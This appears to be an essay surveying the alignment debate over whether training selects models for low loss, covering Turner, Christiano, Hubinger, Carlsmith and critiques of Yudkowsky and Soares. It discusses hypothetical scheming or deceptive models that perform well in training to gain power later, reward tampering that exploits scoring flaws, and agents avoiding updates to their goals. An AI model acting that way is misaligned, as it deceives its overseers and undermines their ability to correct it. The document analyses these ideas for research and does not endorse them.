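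If the hypothesis holds, the results put bounds on the costs. The network trained with $\beta = 0.7$ must have the highest cost and the one trained with $\beta = 0.99$ the lowest, with a difference of between 0.00007 and 0.000125. Training with a lower $\beta$ would then produce a more informative network at a higher cost, much as the Bayesian formula includes a penalty for complexity. But the Bayesian penalty is derived from the shape of the loss around each solution, while Caplin and colleagues infer their costs from the same choices the costs are meant to explain. To test whether the costs have predictive value, one would have to estimate them from some values of $\beta$ and then check whether they predict which network training produces at others.

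## The dispute over whether training selects models for low loss

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often say that training selects models for low loss. They disagree about what this implies for the goals of future systems. The phrase can stand for three claims, and different observations would count against each:

| Claim | What it describes | What would count against it |
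|---|---|---|
| A loss ranks models by their outputs on the training data | A definition | Nothing, once the loss and data are fixed |
| Training tends to find models that rank high | The result of training | Runs that often stall far above the loss the same network can reach |
| The trained model itself aims for low loss | Computation inside the model | A model that passes up a lower loss it can foresee |

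None of these claims implies the next. A loss ranks models even if a badly chosen learning rate keeps training from finding any with low loss. A model can also reach a low loss through behaviors that suit the training data, without computing anything about the loss.

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, cites an example from his colleague Quintin Pope. Training pushed the language model GPT-3 to predict text accurately, but a user can easily prompt it to pick hard examples for its own future training, which increases its prediction errors. GPT-3 is therefore not trying to keep its errors low over time. The example doesn't rule out a narrower aim, such as predicting the next word as well as possible, because picking hard examples may be the most likely continuation of the prompt.

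### A ranking of systems and a goal for a system

Evan Hubinger explained the usual terms in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Some trained models may themselves search for good outputs, and the objective that guides this search can differ from the loss function. Outer alignment means matching the loss to what the designers want, and inner alignment means matching the model's own objective to the loss.

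Turner argues that these definitions mix up different meanings of "loss". He distinguishes four:

- the physical computation that a machine performs during training
- the mathematical function about which people prove theorems
- a loss that "represents" a designer's goal
- a loss that an agent cares about keeping low

He would keep the physical and mathematical meanings. He would have developers describe the thinking they want in a model and explain how the loss will produce it, instead of saying that a loss represents a goal.

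The same ambiguity came up in an interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, which Turner quotes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether "objective" meant a goal for the system to adopt rather than an objective for ranking systems. Christiano agreed, but added that people equivocate between the two. He said designers start with a ranking of systems and then hope that the trained system adopts the same thing as its goal.

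An objective over systems scores a whole chess program, for example by its win rate, while an objective that the program adopts scores positions or plans. Gradient descent uses the first kind of objective to change the program's parameters, but no step copies that objective into the program.

Hubinger has since said his terminology mistakenly assumed that developers should first find a loss that matches their goal and then train a model to optimise it. He now prefers "training stories", in which a developer describes the intended model and explains why training would produce that model rather than another.

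### Loss as a source of updates

Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He argues that a loss can produce a good model without describing one, because it affects the network only through the updates to its parameters. In ordinary training the network never receives the loss as an input, so an engineer could erase the loss code after every step and restore it before the next without changing the result.

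Animal trainers may reward a behavior that isn't their final goal because it makes the next stage easier to learn. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, for example, a trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws.

Spectral decoupling is a similar case in machine learning. Its penalty made networks rely less on colour in Colored MNIST by changing the updates they received, even though nobody wants a classifier to have exactly the moderate confidence that the penalty favours.

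Turner also thinks it is dangerous to build a system that actually aims for a high score, because it would have a reason to look for mistakes in the scoring. He is 95% confident that any method of grading real-world plans gives high marks to some plans for irrelevant reasons. Penalising a system for tampering may not help if it cares about its total score over a long period. If tampering loses 1,000 points once but then gains 10 extra points a day, the system comes out ahead after 100 days. This is a good argument against giving a system that goal, but it doesn't show that accurate scoring is unimportant during training, since the scores determine the updates.

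Turner's other evidence is human behaviour. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the reward signals in his brain, even though past rewards helped to form his loyalty. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner alignment framework, which would halve its odds. Christiano objects that human brains don't seem to run on reinforcement learning alone, so we can learn little from human motives about what reinforcement learning produces.

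Turner's argument shows that a loss need not represent a goal. It doesn't follow that training fails to favour low-loss models, because each update tends to lower the loss. Turner accepts that "trained to basically minimize loss" is sometimes a fair approximation, and he would simply reward a chess program for winning.

He also said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if, within about a year, it hadn't led to verified findings that researchers would otherwise have missed. Studying updates step by step can yield predictions. Tsiolis and colleagues, for example, predicted the order in which a model learns ImageNet classes, but only for a single linear layer with fixed input features.

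### Loss as selection

Christiano thinks the selection view is useful even though gradient descent doesn't find the best possible model. If a kind of bad behaviour would receive a high loss in training, gradient descent should correct it given enough time, so developers need to worry mainly about optimisation failures and harm that occurs before the correction. A model's low loss across many different training environments is also some reason to expect a low loss in new ones.

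Christiano suggests predicting what GPT-3 will write by asking what the best next-word prediction would be on the training distribution, given what the model knows and how well it can reason. He expects this rule to do very well against other short pieces of advice. One could test this by having people predict a model's outputs with different rules. If a rule of similar length based on the history of updates did better, that would count against his view.

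Christiano also argues that model A having a lower loss than model B is a strong initial reason to expect training to produce A. Turner replies that this doesn't explain how training would arrive at A. He points to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but didn't make it their overriding aim. His example refutes the inference from "training selected for X" to "the model aims for X", but not the claim that training tends to find models that do well on X.

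Christiano's step from selection to a model's aims relies on his expectation that a model that deliberately chooses actions leading to reward will outperform one that simply tries to complete the task. This can only be true if the actions that earn the most reward in training sometimes differ from those that best complete the task. Otherwise, both models earn the same reward and selection can't favor either one. Christiano thinks such differences will usually exist, since making a reward perfect would take extraordinary effort. The best test would be to train a capable model with rewards on many tasks whose scoring has different flaws, then give it a new task with a new flaw. The result would support Christiano if the model exploited the new flaw whenever it noticed it, and Turner if it carried on with the intended task.

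Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might form motives, defends a modest version of outer alignment. Suppose designers want a system to do X and reward it for its external behaviour. The result may be bad because they rewarded behaviour other than X, or because the system was rewarded for doing X but acquired the wrong motive. Byrnes thinks it is useful to know which happened. If the reward already tracks X perfectly, he argues, replacing it with one that doesn't would only make things worse, so designers should change something else, such as the training environment.

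Byrnes's distinction is sound, and Turner mostly objects to the terminology. Turner would rather say that training rewarded a bad action. But Byrnes's advice about accurate rewards is too strong as a general rule. The treat for lifted paws helps teach standing, even though it rewards something else.

Rohin Shah's position is close to a compromise. According to Turner, Shah compares the selection view to Newtonian mechanics and the update view to quantum mechanics, because the update view describes learning more accurately but is harder to reason with. The selection view is therefore a reasonable shortcut for people who remember that it sometimes fails.

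The claim that training selects models for low loss is most likely to fail when a model influences its own training data. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 each, and then enters a setting where a blueberry at the end of a maze is worth 100. For a simple choice between the two, the policy gradient on the blueberry's logit is $99\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the blueberry. This is about 25 when $p = 0.5$, but about 0.0001 when $p$ is one in a million. An agent with that one-in-a-million probability would have a 1% chance of finding the blueberry in 10,000 attempts, so training would have almost no opportunity to reinforce blueberry-seeking, despite its much higher reward.

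Turner also suggests that an agent could avoid the maze on purpose because it foresees that the blueberry would change what it wants. A critic replied that an agent able to predict this update could also predict the reward. The critic expected EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model of its environment, to go for the blueberry. Defenders of the example point out that a planning agent may choose by a learned estimate of value, which could still favour raspberries. Running such agents in the maze would settle the question for the particular algorithms tested.

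### Hubinger and Turner on deceptive models

The best-developed exchange followed Carlsmith's (2023) report on deceptive AI, *Scheming AIs*, which defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer at about 25%, assuming the systems were goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

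Critics objected that scheming is an unnecessary detour. A schemer has to work out from its long-term goal that it should do well in training, and then do well, while an honest model can skip the first part. Hubinger answered that doing well in training is hard to specify, so every model needs some way of working out what to do. He compared three:

- An aligned model works out how to be aligned.
- A sycophantic model has a built-in specification of what counts as success in training.
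- A deceptive model works out what counts as success from its knowledge of the world and almost any long-term goal.

If the aligned, sycophantic and deceptive models all perform equally well, the loss doesn't distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on which is easiest for the network to learn. Hubinger suspects that the deceptive and sycophantic models would each usually be easier to learn than the aligned one.

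Turner objected that Hubinger was assuming a strong pressure to do well in training. Researchers often imagine an algorithm, reason in words that it would have a low loss, and conclude that gradient descent will find it. Turner sees no basis for the last step. Hubinger replied that he was assuming only that training selects on some combination of loss and inductive bias. He wasn't assuming that a model thinks about its loss, since the aligned model doesn't. Because nobody knows how training trades off loss against inductive bias, he holds the loss fixed and asks which model the bias favours.

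Hubinger's step is valid if his premise is true. Let $L$ be the loss and $C$ a fixed measure of how strongly the inductive bias disfavours a model. Suppose that training returns the model that minimises

$$L(\theta) + \mu\, C(\theta)$$

for some positive number $\mu$. If another model had an equal or lower loss and a lower $C$, its sum would be lower, which is impossible. The trained model therefore has the lowest $C$ of all models that do at least as well on the loss.

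The level at which one fixes the loss can change the answer. Here are three models with invented numbers:

| Model | Loss | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.10 | 20 |
| Deceptive | 0.10 | 15 |
| Collection of rough habits | 0.12 | 5 |

If a model needs a loss of 0.10 or less, training selects the deceptive model. If 0.12 is good enough, training selects the model with rough habits, and the comparison between the aligned and deceptive models no longer matters. Hubinger recommends holding performance fixed at the level expected of powerful future models, which assumes that rough habits won't be enough to reach it.

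Turner first called this framing somewhat more reasonable, but then denied that we know training selects on such a combination. He had earlier argued that loss constrains training only loosely. As evidence, he noted that developers often stop training early to save computation, and that a small network trained to imitate a larger one's outputs can reach a lower loss than the same small network trained to convergence on the original labels.

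Early stopping shows that training doesn't minimise the loss, but Hubinger's method works at any level of loss. The imitation result shows that ordinary training can miss better models that the network could represent, but only if the comparison uses training loss. A lower loss on new data might only reflect better generalisation. In either case, the imitation result doesn't show whether inductive bias determines which model training selects among those with the same loss.

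The formal results on whether training follows a fixed ranking favor Turner's denial. A suitable $C$ exists for some linear models, but no exact one exists for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error. A linear model stopped early also need not be the shortest one with its level of loss. These results count against an exact rule but don't rule out an approximate one, which might be enough for Hubinger's argument if the difference in $C$ were large.

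We would still need to know what $C$ measures. Carlsmith says that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it is and in what sense gradient descent selects for it. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. But a short program can take a long time to run, and his critics point out that a network needs parameters to carry out each computation. By that measure, the deceptive model's extra reasoning may use more parameters than it saves. Hubinger agrees that the reasoning uses parameters, but doubts that a network could avoid this by memorising the results.

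Turner also asked what we should observe if training selects for low loss. One possible prediction is that a network moved from a lower-loss solution to a higher-loss one should drift back when training resumes. The model that gave narrowly bad medical advice did this when researchers removed the penalty that kept it narrow. The decisive test of Hubinger's argument would compare solutions with the same loss. If a measure of $C$ chosen in advance predicted which of them training finds on new datasets, that would be strong evidence against Turner's view. Hubinger's argument would be weaker if the solution kept changing with the random seed or the order of the examples.

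### Slack

Carlsmith's *On “slack” in training* (2023), a section of the same report, introduces the term “slack” for how loosely training constrains a model. Training with little slack resembles a firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while training with a lot of slack resembles one where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes bring in money. In the invented example, the rough habits remain possible only if training has enough slack to tolerate an extra loss of 0.02.

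Carlsmith admits that he can't make the idea of slack much more precise. He guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He tentatively prefers less slack because it makes the resulting model easier to predict. Some people hope that models will turn out honest even though they accept that human raters will reward some dishonesty. Carlsmith asks why a model that departs from the rewarded behaviour should depart towards honesty.

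Reducing slack doesn't help training choose between goals that get the same reward. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that collects gold objects gets the same reward as one that collects gold coins, however strict the training is. Developers have to add a situation where the two models would act differently, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin.

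Slack also affects how much small advantages matter. *New report* (2023), Carlsmith's summary, includes a rough calculation in which he supposes that a schemer uses 0.1% of its computation to reason about why it should do well in training. Storing a concept such as honesty might take at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, or 0.0001%. Scheming would then add a much larger percentage to computation than it saves in parameters. Nobody knows how to weigh computation against parameters, but with enough slack neither difference would matter.

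The same summary discusses the counting argument, which Carlsmith considers the basis of most arguments for expecting schemers. The argument is that many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training seems likely to produce one of them. Carlsmith's main reservation is that selection can rule out an enormous number of goals. A hundred updates that each rule out half of the remaining goals would leave about one in $10^{30}$. But this works only if the updates distinguish schemers from other models. A schemer whose outputs match an honest model's on every training example has the same loss and the same error signals, so the loss provides no basis for ruling it out.

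Carlsmith also considers arguments about the path that training takes, but notes that they may be irrelevant if gradient descent effectively compares whole classes of models. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives the starting point great weight, and lowers a similar estimate from about 25% to about 15% for the first systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. It argues that models which reason only briefly start with mostly benign, human-like tendencies. Flaws in the reward would have to favour schemers in particular to overcome these tendencies, and most current flaws seem only to encourage other unwanted behaviour. Evidence that common flaws favour long-term scheming would undermine this argument.

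### From inductive bias to goals

In 2025 and 2026, the dispute turned to whether we can learn anything about a model's goals from inductive bias. Theorems about inductive bias concern properties such as the size of weights, the frequencies in a filter or the rank of a matrix. "Honest" and "scheming" describe behaviour across many situations, and no theorem connects such behaviour to these low-level properties. Some researchers therefore avoid the term "inductive bias" and study high-level tendencies directly, for instance whether a model learns a way of behaving more easily if it already has the internal mechanisms for it. Their findings have to be consistent with the low-level theory, but nobody can yet derive them from it.

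A related dispute concerned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers don't get what they train for. In a popular summary of their case, many very different systems could pass the same training test, so training will probably not produce the one its developers intended. Critics replied that the number of possible systems proves little, since networks strongly favour some functions over others. They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the number alone. Networks that can fit random labels still do well on new images when trained on correct labels, which would be very surprising if every function that fit the training data were equally likely.

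Defenders of the summary correctly answered that a function can be simple for a network without being the one people wanted. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers often use patterns that help with prediction but mean nothing to people. The critics therefore refuted the simple counting argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

The book also suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time the training was repeated. The critics cited evidence that training is more regular. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found continuous low-loss paths between the results of separate runs, and in 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks can have compatible representations. The networks that Shi and colleagues trained on 500,000 images also agreed closely when they shared a loss. However, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group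 accuracy on CelebA varied considerably between runs of the same training. Training may therefore be regular in some respects but not in how much a model relies on a shortcut. Regularity also doesn't make a model safe, since every run could produce the same lawn detector.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. A 2026 response proposed selective breeding as a better comparison. Breeders choose which traits to reward and which environments their animals live in, much as developers choose rewards and training data. Breeding has made dogs far friendlier to people than wolves are. The response also argued that gradient descent has advantages over breeding, because it adjusts every parameter directly instead of relying on useful mutations, and because language models can represent concepts such as human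 welfare that no dog's genome contains.

The comparison with dog breeding shows that selection can reliably shape behaviour in environments like those used for selection. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour in other environments, and its proponent concedes that a superintelligent dog might not want the future that people want. A model may also understand human welfare without acting on it. Breeding is also a poor guide to the disagreement between Hubinger and Turner, because a breeder chooses among whole animals based on how they turn out, while gradient descent repeatedly alters a single network.
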